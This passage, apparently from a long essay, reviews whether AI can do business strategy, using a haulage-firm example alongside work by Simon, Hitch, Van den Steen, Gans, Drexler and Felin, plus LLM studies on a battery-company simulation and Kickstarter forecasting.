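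Ben-Haim favours a version called robust satisficing, which picks the option whose estimate could be furthest off with the result still acceptable. If the firm needs a site worth at least 4 million, the estimate for the familiar site (6 million, with a typical error of 0.5 million) could be too high by $(6-4)/0.5 = 4$ typical errors. The estimate for the obscure site (7 million, with a typical error of 2 million) could be too high by only 1.5. The firm buys the familiar site, as it did after shrinking the estimates, but this time it doesn't need to know $\mu$ or $\tau$. The choice depends on how much the firm needs, and if it needs 5.9 million, the obscure site is more robust.

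The economist Reinhard Selten extended satisficing to several goals at once in his theory of aspiration adaptation. The decision maker sets a level for each goal, ranks the goals by urgency and chooses in advance which level to lower first if no plan meets them all. The owners might want at least 4 million in profit, at least 60% of the shares in family hands and at most ten redundancies. They rank redundancies as most urgent and choose to lower the profit level first. No plan meets all three levels, so they lower the profit level to 3 million, and a smaller rented depot now qualifies. If that plan leaves room for improvement, they tighten the most urgent level, to nine redundancies. They have resolved the conflict without deciding how much profit a job is worth, and they can adjust the levels as circumstances change. But somebody still has to set the levels and the order, and the two sisters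 may disagree about those as well.

*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small decision program based on Selten's theory and built at the company Evercursion. In one example, a firm can patch a hacked server at once, which is fast but less secure, or isolate it first, which is secure but slow. A program that isn't given the firm's priorities can only learn how often past users chose each option. The Evercursion program takes the priorities as a separate input, along with a minimum level for each goal, and refuses to choose if every option falls below a minimum. It got 83% of 352 security tests right, against 78% for a similar program that received the priorities as part of its text. On another 200 tests, the simpler program scored higher, by 85.5% to 81.5%. Selten's structure therefore didn't clearly improve the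 choices, but it let users trace each refusal to a particular minimum.

### People use proxies too

Human strategists also rely on proxies. Boards chase quarterly profits, and universities count citations. Goodhart was writing about economic policy, not machines. A system's imperfect objective is therefore not enough to show that a person should decide instead.

But people usually compare fewer plans than a program does. A board that compares three equally good plans will overrate its choice by 0.85 times the typical error, while a program that compares a million such plans, with independent errors, will overrate its choice by nearly five times that error. A proxy that has worked well for a board for years can therefore fail once the firm gives it to a program, which is one reason to check how well an objective is specified before delegating a decision.

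People can also abandon a target that no longer serves its purpose, like the owner who decided to sell, but they often don't, especially when their bonus depends on it. Sarma warns that professionals who have to check AI output under tight quotas come to look only for the expected surface features. A firm that pays its managers strictly by a target gives them a strong reason to keep pursuing it as the program would, and so loses much of the benefit of having people in charge.

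## Whether a strategic decision can be split into well-defined parts

The haulage firm can settle some questions about the depot separately. It has to forecast demand, compare sites and work out how many lorries the depot needs. Narrow systems are good at problems like these, so their defenders can grant that the decision as a whole is open-ended and still hold that the firm can reach it through a series of well-defined problems, with a program working on each.

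### Simon's architect

Simon (1973) made this case in detail in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. He begins with the usual requirements for a well-structured problem. There must be a definite test for a solution, which a machine can apply. The solver must be able to represent the start, the goal, every state in between, every move it might consider and anything it might learn on the way. If the problem involves the outside world, the solver's model must predict the effects of each move with complete accuracy. All of this must take a feasible amount of computing.

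The five-junction map meets these requirements if its times are right, but very little else does. Even chess falls short, because no program can search to the end of the game. The program picks the move that scores best on an approximate measure, the opponent makes an unexpected reply, and the program has a new problem to solve. Simon calls chess well structured "in the small", over a single move, but ill structured over a whole game. He concludes that the boundary between the two kinds of problem is vague and depends on how powerful the solver is. Problems are hardly ever well structured to begin with, and people make them so when they prepare them for a solver.

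Simon's main example is an architect who has to design a house and doesn't want to copy a standard plan. She has no test for whether a design is the right one. The client has mentioned a number of rooms and a budget, which Simon says architects multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting. She could build a dome or an A-frame, out of wood, marble, camel hide or ice, and no list would cover everything she might consider. She also can't predict exactly how the finished house will perform, just as Frank Lloyd Wright presumably didn't intend his roofs to leak, as they often did.

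The designer of a house starts by breaking up the task. A house needs a floor plan and a structure. The structure needs supports, a roof, walls and utilities, and the utilities include heating. When she gets to the heating, she has a problem she can solve by calculation. The system must keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, a difference of 75 degrees. If the house has 2,000 square feet of outer wall, and each square foot loses 0.1 British thermal units (BTU) an hour per degree, the walls lose 0.1 × 2,000 × 75 = 15,000 BTU an hour. She can then look for the cheapest system that replaces that heat.

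Simon found the same pattern in a 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord specified the speed, range, guns and armour in general terms. Naval constructors then drew the hull, engineers placed the engines, and gunnery experts placed the magazines. Some fourteen departments took part, each with a fairly well-defined task. Late in the design, they generally found that their requirements clashed, and they met to agree on compromises. Simon saw no reason to think AI needed fundamentally new ideas to work in this way.

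### What brings up the next problem

Besides the ability to solve each problem, the architect needs a large memory and a way to notice when part of it becomes relevant. In Simon's design for a program, one component works on the current subproblem. Another compares the state of the work with long-term memory and adds any goals, limits or options it recognises as relevant. Simon acknowledged that no existing program had a large memory of this kind.

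The haulage firm lacked this when it overlooked the lorry ban. A planner who remembers a ban in another city might think of it when she sees that the road to the depot passes a school, but a program whose memory holds only land prices and journey times will not. Simon accepts that some requirements can stay unused in memory because nothing prompts the solver to recall them, and that solvers tend to force new information into categories they already have. His method lets the solver expand the frame during the work, but only with what is in memory or what the solver learns from the outside world.

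The outside world can be a good source of information. Simon describes a robot that revises its picture of a room whenever its actions turn out differently from what it predicted. The firm would learn about the ban in the same way, but only after it had built the depot.

Simon also had an answer for critics who say that the real thinking goes into formulating a problem and the rest is routine. He and Allen Newell had argued that if this were true, someone given several tasks of the same kind would find only the first one difficult. This is a fair reply for route planning, where each of the day's thousands of routes still takes work after somebody has formulated the problem. It is less convincing for a firm that builds one depot in ten years, because the firm is nearly always on its first task.

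### When every part is optimal and the whole is not

Simon conceded that an architect who designs components one at a time may neglect the connections between them, or undo an earlier solution without noticing. Economists at the RAND Corporation had studied the same problem in organisations twenty years before, under the name "suboptimisation". Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, warned that calculating with the wrong criterion is "equivalent to answering the wrong questions". McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, a lecture elaborating on Hitch's article, defines suboptimisation as choosing from a fairly narrow range of options below the top level of an organisation. A sales department that maximises sales per dollar of selling expense can keep improving that ratio while the firm's profit falls.

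Suppose the haulage firm's transport department decides how often lorries collect goods from a warehouse, and a separate department runs the warehouse. Fewer collections mean fuller lorries and lower transport costs, but goods wait longer, so the warehouse has to be bigger. Each department uses a program that finds the cheapest way to do its own job. The table gives the monthly costs.

| Collections | Transport | Warehouse | Whole firm |
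|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | £50,000 | £20,000 | £70,000 |
| Twice a week | £35,000 | £45,000 | £80,000 |
| Once a week | £28,000 | £70,000 | £98,000 |

If the transport program considers only the first two schedules, it picks two collections a week, and the firm overpays by £10,000 a month. If it searches more thoroughly and also considers the third, the firm overpays by £28,000. The warehouse program makes no mistake either, since it finds the cheapest warehouse for whatever schedule it receives.

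The firm can fix this by charging the transport department for the extra storage it causes. The three schedules then cost that department £50,000, £60,000 and £78,000, so its program selects daily collections. McKean discusses similar arrangements in the American armed forces, where some units had begun to charge others for supplies. He thought that soldiers who had to buy their clothes out of an allowance would look after them, as the Defense Department wanted, but that they might make choices that suited the department less well if they also had to buy their rifles and hand grenades out of it.

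Dantzig and Wolfe's *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs* shows how to split a large linear program into smaller ones under a coordinating program. A linear program is an optimisation problem whose objective and limits are all sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. In each cycle, the coordinating program gives every part a new objective, and every part sends back its best plan under that objective. Together, the parts and the coordinator solve the original problem. This makes a large problem easier to solve, but the problem must be completely specified before it is divided, so the method can't turn an ill-defined problem into a set of well-defined ones.

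In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (1956), Hitch wrote that the point of his earlier article was that researchers can cut a problem down to a workable size and still reach valid conclusions, if the criterion for the small problem is consistent with the higher aims. They don't have to solve the larger problem, only recognise its general features.

Hitch's example is a screen of warships that protects a convoy from submarines. An analyst might try to maximise the probability that no submarine gets through, but the best solution would be to keep every ship in harbour. If the analyst rules that out, the next answer is an extremely dense screen, which leaves enough warships for only a few convoys, so perhaps too little shipping crosses the Atlantic. Hitch advises suspicion of any criterion that needs repeated new constraints to stop it giving absurd results. The analyst could see what was wrong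 because everyone agreed that the navy was there to get shipping across. The owners of the haulage firm haven't agreed on what the depot is for, so there is no settled aim against which to check the criteria for its parts.

### The choices that guide the others

When people complain that an organisation has no strategy, they usually mean that its actions made sense individually but not together. Van den Steen (2013), in *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, starts from this complaint and defines strategy as "the smallest set of (core) choices to optimally guide the other choices". In his model, several people each make one decision about a shared project, and each knows little about what the others will do. A strategist can look into a few of the decisions and announce choices for them, so that everyone else can fit their own decisions to those choices.

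Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, uses a version of this model with three decisions. Each decision $d_k$ has a choice $T_k$ that would be correct if nothing else mattered, and making it is worth $\alpha_k$. Each pair of decisions that fit together is worth a further $\gamma$. The project earns

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\alpha_k\,\mathbf 1(d_k=T_k)+\gamma\sum_{k<l}\mathbf 1\big((d_k,d_l)\in T_{kl}\big),$$

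where $T_{kl}$ is the set of choices that fit together and $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the haulage firm must choose a depot, a fleet and a type of customer. It earns $\alpha$ = 4 million for each choice that is best on its own, and $\gamma$ = 3 million for each pair of choices that fit together. The best separate choices are a large depot by the motorway, a fleet of vans, which are cheap this year, and factories as customers. The depot suits factories, but vans suit neither, so the firm earns 3 × 4 + 3 = 15 million. On their own, heavy lorries are a worse choice than vans, but they fit both the depot and the customers, so with lorries the firm earns 2 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 17 million. If the owners announce that the firm will carry pallets for factories, the managers of the depot and the fleet have most of the guidance they need.

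More accurate narrow tools can make this worse. In Gans's model, a manager picks the option that is best on its own if its value times her confidence in it exceeds the value of fitting in with the rest of the firm. A fleet manager who is 60% sure about vans compares 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 million with 3 million and fits in. If a forecasting program makes her 95% sure, she compares 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 million with 3 million and buys the vans. The firm gains 3.8 million in expected value from a better fleet decision but loses 6 million because the fleet no longer fits the depot or the customers.

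Van den Steen's results also partly favour narrow systems. In a simple example with 1,000 choices that all affect one another equally, the strategist never investigates more than six or seven of them, and one is enough if everybody has the same objective. Programs could then make almost all the remaining choices. But the most strategic choices tend to be those with many strong links to others, and a program built for buying lorries has no representation of depots or customers. People must also learn something from the choice that they couldn't have guessed, so a decision not to carry parcels can guide a whole firm in a way that "maximise shareholder value" can't. Irreversibility, which many accounts treat as a mark of a strategic decision, always makes having a strategy more valuable but doesn't necessarily make a choice more strategic on this definition.

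What would change if the strategist were an AI? Gans compares giving it authority over a decision with letting it only advise. If the AI is right with probability $\nu_S$, the manager is right with probability $\nu_P$, and she follows its advice with probability $\rho$, then advice leads to the correct choice with probability

$$\rho\,\nu_S+(1-\rho)\,\nu_P.$$

Suppose that the right depot is worth 10 million, the AI is right 90% of the time, and the manager 60%. With authority, the AI's choice is worth 9 million on average. If it can only advise, and she follows it 80% of the time, the result is worth 8.4 million. If she follows it only 40% of the time, the result is worth 7.2 million. Authority therefore adds 0.6 million when she trusts the AI and 1.8 million when she doesn't. (Some of Gans's later formulas use the manager's confidence even when she follows the AI, which is inconsistent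 with this one, but they too make authority less valuable as agreement rises.)

Gans concludes that an AI strategist needs little formal authority where it has plenty of data to show that it is right. In his illustration, managers follow an AI's advice about supply chains 85% of the time and a human's 70% of the time, but for entry into a new market they follow the AI's 40% of the time and the human's 80%. The depot decision is like market entry. Authority would ensure that the AI's choice was carried out, but if the AI is right only half the time, this would reduce the expected value from the manager's 6 million to 5 million. Gans therefore expects authority to be most useful in areas with a moderate amount of data, where the AI is already good but hasn't yet convinced people.

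All these figures are assumptions. Gans portrays AI as analytical and strong on data but weak on intuition. He calls this picture a caricature, and the recommendations depend on it, though the arithmetic about trust doesn't. That arithmetic also fits Van den Steen (2018). *Strategy and the Strategist* finds that a chief executive's strategy is both better and better executed than an outsider's, which Gans explains by the executive's control over what happens next. A more serious limitation for the present question is that the managers in the model know exactly which choices fit together. At a real firm, discovering that vans don't suit a motorway depot may be a large part of the work.

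### Many specialised services

The engineer Eric Drexler took the idea of dividing up work much further in his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that AI could develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service would be developing new ones. Together they could do whatever a general agent could do, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own. He used engineering design as one model for planning, in which some systems produce proposals, others test them, and people choose among the results.

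This answers part of the objection to narrow systems. The collection can add a service when a new kind of task turns up, so it isn't narrow even if each service is. If somebody at the haulage firm asks about the risk of new traffic laws, the collection can build a service to forecast it.

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that Drexler's approach would extend to work such as running a company. That work takes long-term planning and a broad understanding of the ways many factors interact, and a service that could do it would look much like the general agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo also thought that a single system might outperform a set of modules because it can apply all its information to a task, while each module has only what the others pass on to it.

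Companies already consist of specialists who pass on only part of what they know, as Drexler could point out, but those specialists are general-purpose people. A transport manager who hears at a school meeting that parents want lorries off the road can tell the owners, although nobody asked her to monitor local politics. A scheduling program would have no place to record it. Developments since 2019 have mostly supported Ngo's view on integration, since the leading AI systems are general-purpose models rather than collections of specialised ones. However, they often work as Drexler described, on bounded tasks that somebody has set. His proposal is still attractive for safety, but it doesn't specify who or what requests the next service, a function that Simon assigned to memory.

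### Where tools for well-defined problems stop

Csaszar and colleagues divide strategic work into four levels by the kind of causal reasoning it requires. They adapt a three-step scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished between observing a pattern, predicting the effect of an action, and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The haulage examples in the table are illustrations.

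| Level | Question | At the haulage firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | What will happen if things continue? | How many deliveries will there be next spring? |
| 2. Intervention | What happens if we do this familiar thing? | Would a discount bring in new customers? |
| 3. Extrapolation | What would happen if we did something new to us? | Would a parcel company's way of running depots work for us? |
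| 4. A new model | What would make this future possible? | Could hauliers share a network and do without depots? |

Moving from the first level to the second is harder than it looks. A food delivery company such as DoorDash might observe that customers with discount coupons order more. But coupons change the behaviour of only some customers, so a company that sends them to everyone gives money away to people who would have ordered anyway. An experiment can show which customers respond. For the third level, Csaszar and colleagues give the example of Apple, which had successfully designed its own phone chips and reasoned that it could do the same for laptops. For the fourth, they cite Sam Walton's creation of Walmart.

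They write that there are many tools for the first two levels, drawn from statistics, machine learning, operations research, marketing and finance. These tools all assume that the problem is well defined, the options are known, and the causes are reasonably well understood. At the third level, the relevant data come from a different setting, and someone has to judge whether the differences between the two settings matter. At the fourth, most of the data needed to test the idea won't exist until someone has paid to try it.

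Go programs constantly evaluate positions that nobody has played, so novelty alone doesn't explain why the tools stop there. But a firm that copies a parcel company's depots has no rulebook like Go's to work from. Csaszar and colleagues also leave open whether AI could succeed at the upper levels by prediction and search, without reasoning about causes as people do. They therefore treat how much authority a firm gives its AI as separate from these levels.

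*The Strategic Value of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making* (Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how well a program can do at the first level. It tested machine-learning models on predicting how the stock market would react to company acquisitions. According to Csaszar and colleagues, models trained on extensive historical data can outperform human decision makers where the evidence is noisy and many of the clues overlap. People find it hard to weigh many clues consistently, whereas a program can combine them to reduce error. If nine clues each misjudge the market's reaction by about 3 percentage points, and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by only 1 point.

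The task also suits a program because it is cleanly separated from the rest of the decision. There are many past acquisitions to learn from, and the share price provides a score soon after each announcement. But that score measures investors' expectations of the deal, which may turn out to be wrong years later. A firm that ranks a hundred possible purchases by predicted reaction will also tend to overrate the top one, for the same reason that it overrated the best of ten depot sites. The prediction can begin only after somebody has named a company to buy. Whether the firm should grow by buying others at all is the kind of choice that guides the rest, in Van den Steen's sense.

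### What the split requires

The simplest condition concerns the connections between the parts. If $x$ is the choice of site and $y$ the choice of fleet, the value of the whole can be written as

$$V(x,y)=F(x)+G(y)+I(x,y),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are the values of the two choices taken separately and $I$ is the effect of combining them. If $I$ is zero, two programs that never communicate will find the best combination. They will also find it if the best site and the best fleet each beat their nearest alternative by more than $I$ can vary. Suppose the best site leads by 3 million and the best fleet by 2 million. If combining them differently can change the total by at most 1 million, the firm can safely decide each separately. In the example with the vans, the best fleet led by 4 million, but the value of fitting together could vary by 6 million, so the split failed.

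When the connections are stronger than that, the firm has to build them into the parts with a charge like the one for warehouse space or an announcement like the one about factories. Somebody must then understand the connections well enough to set the charge and know what the whole is for. Hitch's analysts could do this because they only needed to recognise the general features of the larger problem. So could the owners, once they had decided what they wanted from the depot.

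The firm must also be able to find missing parts and reopen finished ones before it is too late. Architects can redraw a floor plan when they get to the heating, and the navy's departments settled their differences while the battleship was still being designed. Much of the depot decision can be revised in the same way. After the owners have chosen to serve factories from a site by the motorway, programs can compare sites, size the fleet and plan the routes, and the firm can rerun them whenever an assumption changes. Rerunning them won't help after the firm has paid for the building. If it rents for a year first, it has twelve months in which to learn about the lorry ban and still change its plans.

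## Whether general-purpose language models can do strategy

The owners of the haulage firm could describe the depot decision to a language model in ordinary words, including their argument about redundancies, and have an answer within minutes. Nobody would have to divide up the decision or list the options, states and payoffs first.

Developers nevertheless train these models on a task that is as well defined as chess. A training program splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and has a neural network predict each token from the ones before it. The program adjusts the network's settings $\theta$ to make

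$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

as small as possible, where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gave to $w_t$, the token that actually came next. Suppose a news report says that a depot closed because of a lorry ban. If the network gives "ban" a probability of 50%, the word adds 0.69 to the total. If it gives 1%, the word adds 4.61. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, put the training text of the latest models in early 2024 at about 13 trillion tokens, which a person reading day and night would need more than 164,000 years to get through. A network can't predict that much text well without picking up a great deal about business, law and how people argue. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Newer "reasoning" models also write out intermediate steps before they answer.

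This makes a language model hard to place on the scale from narrow to general. Its training solves one optimisation problem, but people can give the finished model problems that nobody has formalised. When it answers the owners, it generally isn't searching a fixed list of depots for the highest score. Its frame includes almost anything it can put into words, which makes it much wider than a planning program's and much harder to inspect.

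A wide frame could have helped with the lorry ban. A model trained on reports of traffic restrictions in other cities may well mention a ban that nobody at the firm has thought of. The owners couldn't rely on this, because language models can be surprisingly poor at noticing that information is missing, as the computer scientist Jessica Hullman points out in *Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2026). Old text can supply ideas that, like the ban, are new only to the firm, but strategy scholars disagree about whether it can also supply ideas that are new to everyone.

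### The language model of 1633

Felin and Holweg argue that general-purpose language models can't do strategy. They imagine a model in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, trained on everything people had written by then. Nearly all the scientific texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and Ptolemy's calculations, which were based on that view, predicted the planets' movements with remarkable accuracy. Asked about Galileo, the model would reply that he was deluded, because its only measure of truth is how often a claim appears. It would be more likely to accept Tycho Brahe's astrology, which was popular among educated people, than Galileo's claims.

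People, by contrast, can believe something before the data support it. Felin and Holweg call this a data-belief asymmetry, and their main example is heavier-than-air flight. The Wright brothers split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew what experiments to run and what data to collect. Similarly, an owner who suspects that hauliers could share a network and do without depots has no figures to prove it, but she can use her theory to decide which firms to approach and what to try first.

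In the 2026 debate, Teppo Felin adds that AI learns what works on average across many cases, whereas a firm's advantage depends on how it differs from other firms. He also thinks opportunities tend to lie where informed people disagree, and cites a 2025 study in which disagreement among judges of start-ups was the best predictor of success. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from how models choose words. A few common continuations get most of the probability, so a model is very good at expressing the centre of opinion on a subject and seldom produces anything far from it.

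Training rewards a language model for predicting every text, including the unpopular ones, so the model does not have to adopt the majority's opinion, contrary to the thought experiment's assumption. To predict how a passage by Copernicus continues, a model needs some representation of his argument, and a user could ask for that argument and for the evidence that would decide the matter. It remains unclear whether the model could identify his argument as the correct one. Felin's point about averages has a similar weakness, because the owners can describe their firm in the prompt, and the model then predicts what follows from that description. However, its prediction will be poor if few firms in its training text resemble theirs.

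Felin believes a real version of the experiment supports him. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained models called Ranke-4B on books and newspapers published before cut-off dates such as 1913, and he says they can only summarise how people of the time wrote about the future. However, he gives no scores. The models also have only 4 billion adjustable settings, while McBride puts large modern models at close to a trillion, so their failure is weak evidence about what all such models can do.

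McBride goes further and claims that current language models can make neither scientific nor strategic breakthroughs. Felin and Holweg are more careful, acknowledging in a footnote that future AI might reproduce the kinds of reasoning they consider uniquely human. McBride's claim about science is out of date, since AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. Mathematics is a favourable field, though, because a computer can check a proof without knowing what most people think, and nobody has a similar way to check a plan for hauliers to share a network.

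### Can strategy be made verifiable?

Felipe Csaszar, Felin's main opponent in the debate, also regards checking as the central problem. He defines strategy as choosing present actions that create superior future value. By this definition, strategy depends on foresight, so a system with better foresight does strategy better, whether or not it reasons as people do. He notes that a dishwasher doesn't clean plates the way a person does. People, too, can learn only from past experience. Karim Lakhani takes a similar view and adds that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, and that even the Wright brothers drew on 30 years of aviation research.

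Csaszar expects language models to become components of larger systems, rather than chatbots that a chief executive asks what to do. In these systems, one model would propose a plan, another would criticise it, and others would simulate competitors and customers. Such a system could generate and score millions of combinations of business models and markets. He compares this with chess and Go programs, which evaluate each position roughly but make up for it by examining enormous numbers of positions.

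The comparison leaves out the optimiser's curse. A chess program can search widely with a rough evaluation because the rules determine exactly where each move leads, so looking further ahead corrects many of its errors. A firm that scores a million business plans has no such rules, so the more plans it scores, the more it will overrate the winner, unless its scoring also improves.

Csaszar argues that researchers must improve the scoring. He wants three kinds of test: predictions of real outcomes, such as the stock market's reaction to a strategic announcement; expert ratings of AI plans against human ones; and tests of the abilities a firm would want in a chief executive. The results would give a system feedback to learn from, as wins and losses do in chess.

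All of these are proxies. Expert ratings, for instance, reward plans that experts already find convincing, which would bring back the conventional thinking that worries Felin. Hullman thinks AI might learn what makes routine decisions such as marketing campaigns succeed, because there are many past results to learn from, but that it isn't clear what a correct example would look like for a big decision where innovation matters. Csaszar would keep people in charge where the stakes are high and feedback is weak, as in the depot decision. His "yes" is therefore more conditional than his essay's title, *Yes—If We Make Strategy Verifiable*, might suggest.

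He had raised some of Felin's concerns himself. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) warned that models trained on past data might reproduce widely accepted strategies. In their experiments, as Allen and McDonald summarise them, evaluators slightly preferred business plans that GPT-3.5 had edited, by 0.14 standard deviations. The same model's ratings of start-ups correlated at 0.52 with those of expert judges. But researchers would have to compare the ratings with the start-ups' outcomes to know whether the model or the experts were right, because agreement between them doesn't show that.

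### Eight years in charge of a battery company

Allen and McDonald measured outcomes in Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use for teaching. The player runs a battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At the start, an established battery technology brings in about 80% of revenue, and supercapacitors, a newer technology, bring in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between the two. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the old batteries. Supercapacitors can then replace them, but only after several years of steady research, so the player has to start funding that research while the old business still looks healthy. The player can also be fired for repeated losses or very inaccurate sales forecasts.

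Solutions to the exercise are in circulation, so a model might remember one. The researchers therefore rewrote the briefing and changed the names, calling the company "EnergyCo" and the supercapacitor a "Quantum Storage Cell". To check that the models wouldn't recognise the exercise, they asked six of them how to win Back Bay Battery, and four described the simulation in detail. When they asked about the EnergyCo simulation, none gave any useful advice.

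The study tested 34 models, 21 proprietary and 13 open, some in August 2025 and others in December 2025. Each model's score was the average of three measures, each scaled from 0 to 1: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from the new technology in the final year. The study compared these scores with the first attempts of 249 MBA students from 2018 to 2025.

Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the students. By early 2025, several models had overtaken the student average. OpenAI's o3-mini ranked first, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the students, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 in the December runs. In March 2026, the public leaderboard, *BBB Benchmark*, still described a "recent regression by the latest state-of-the-art models". Companies have since replaced all these models with stronger ones, and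 the leaderboard's description doesn't show how the newer models would do.

The models that fell behind earned high profits from the old batteries and underfunded the new ones. In explaining one decision, GPT-5 said it would pause all research on the new technology because of its long lead times and poor fit with current demand. This resembles the firm whose program looked three years ahead and never tried the new business. Being fired earlier also reduced these models' revenue, but they neglected the new technology even in an easier version without firing.

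Release dates don't explain this well, though Allen and McDonald present it as a decline in the latest models. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, and one scored below the students while the other came second. Claude Sonnet 4, which also did well, came out a month later. The worst-performing recent models were mostly their makers' larger systems, so how companies build and train those systems may matter more than when they release them.

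Another complication is that the designers deliberately didn't tell the models what to maximise, as in real strategy, and then chose the weights for the score. Suppose one model gets 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology, and another gets 0.6 for all three. With equal weights, the second wins by 0.60 to 0.43. If profit counts for 70% and the others for 15% each, the first wins by 0.69 to 0.60. A model that assumed the owners wanted profit over eight years would look like a poor strategist under equal weights and a good one under the profit-heavy weights. Allen and McDonald also call the comparison with the students imperfect. The students had a hint about what the exercise was testing, because their course covered new technologies that displace old ones.

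A misread goal can't be the whole explanation, however. When told to focus on the new technology, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only a little and still did worse than the best models had without the hint. The instruction harmed o3-mini, which overspent on the new technology, lost money and got fired much earlier. One sentence in the haulage firm's prompt could therefore decide which strategy a model recommends.

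The simulation also sets the options in advance, whereas a strategist would normally have to work them out. A model's decision each year is a list of 14 numbers, so it can't license the technology, buy a rival or sell the company. Competitors appear in news reports and as pressure on prices, but they don't respond to the player as a rival haulier would. The results are therefore mainly evidence of how a model balances the present against the future, which is only part of strategy.

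### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked 19 language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended. The predictions were collected between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the campaigns were still running, so nobody could look up the answers.

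The models, managers and investors all worked from the same anonymous project summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every project with every other in both orders, a total of 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. The number of comparisons each project won determined its place in that model's ranking. Each manager compared three pairs, and the researchers combined all the managers' judgements into one ranking. The investors sorted all 30 projects by hand, on camera, without a computer's help.

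The researchers scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the final result. For 30 projects without ties, this is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{30\,(30^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places by which the forecast misplaced project $i$. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The column of typical errors in the table gives the root-mean-square value of $d_i$ that each score implies.

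| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical error, in places | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 6 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 11 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 12 | 52% |
| Random order | 0 | 12 | 50% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the best investor's share of correctly ordered pairs as roughly 60%, which would make the gap larger.)

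Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over the managers is clear, but its lead over the best investor is less certain. With only 30 projects, the difference between 0.74 and 0.45 narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Gemini's score was also the highest of 19 models, so it probably includes some luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, since four versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71. In a second round with 26 other projects and no human forecasters, the models scored slightly lower, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were again among the strongest.

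The study's design may have helped the models. The models built their rankings from hundreds of small comparisons, whereas the investors had to rank everything at once. GPT-5 also wrote the summaries, which could have favoured other versions of GPT-5, although a Google model came first. One leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, did poorly. It scored 0.34, below two of the three investors and below Gemma 3 4B, a very small open model that scored 0.55.

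An investor might care more about finding the few big successes than about ranking every project. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and the top five collected nearly nine-tenths of all the money. The managers' combined top five did surprisingly well, raising 85% as much as the true top five, while the best investor's choices raised only 50%. Several models' choices also raised more than 83%. This is some evidence against Felin's view that prediction from past data misses exceptional ventures. He cites a 2025 study in which venture capitalists who adopted data-driven tools became less likely to back the rare start-ups that turned into major successes. But a Kickstarter campaign that raises nearly half a million dollars is only modestly exceptional, and picking out a venture that creates a new industry would be a harder test.

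### Why picking a winner is easier than choosing a strategy

The tournament lacked most of what makes the depot decision strategic. The 30 products already existed, so the forecasters didn't have to come up with options themselves. Their forecasts didn't change what a project raised, and no competitor reacted to them. The goal was a single sum of money, which everyone could look up soon afterwards. The haulage firm faces a similar task when it has already decided to grow by buying companies and is ranking the candidates.

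Even there, the firm's own work affects the result. A depot's profit depends partly on how well the firm runs it, and a takeover can fail because the two firms' managers can't work together. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge both this and the lack of strategic interaction. They claim AI has shown an advantage in evaluating ventures but leave open whether it can devise a strategy under uncertainty.

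Together, the two experiments also suggest that strategic ability isn't a single skill. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the best at predicting which ventures would raise money, but both scored below the average student when they ran the battery company. A firm that chose an AI adviser for its forecasting record could get one that neglects every new business.

Strategists also need to draw analogies, for instance to judge whether a parcel company's way of running depots would suit a haulier. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam tested this in 2026, and Csaszar and colleagues report that language models were better than people at picking, from several competing analogies, the one whose structure fitted the problem. That would help the haulage firm compare analogies it already had, but finding one nobody has proposed is closer to the work Felin has in mind.

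### When a model fails to use what it has worked out

A language model can contain good information about an opponent and still choose badly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied this in three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game: simplified poker, a word game in which one player secretly lacks a word that the others know, and two-action games like matching pennies, with varying payoffs. In the two-action games, the opponent chose between its actions with fixed odds, which the model had to infer from earlier rounds.

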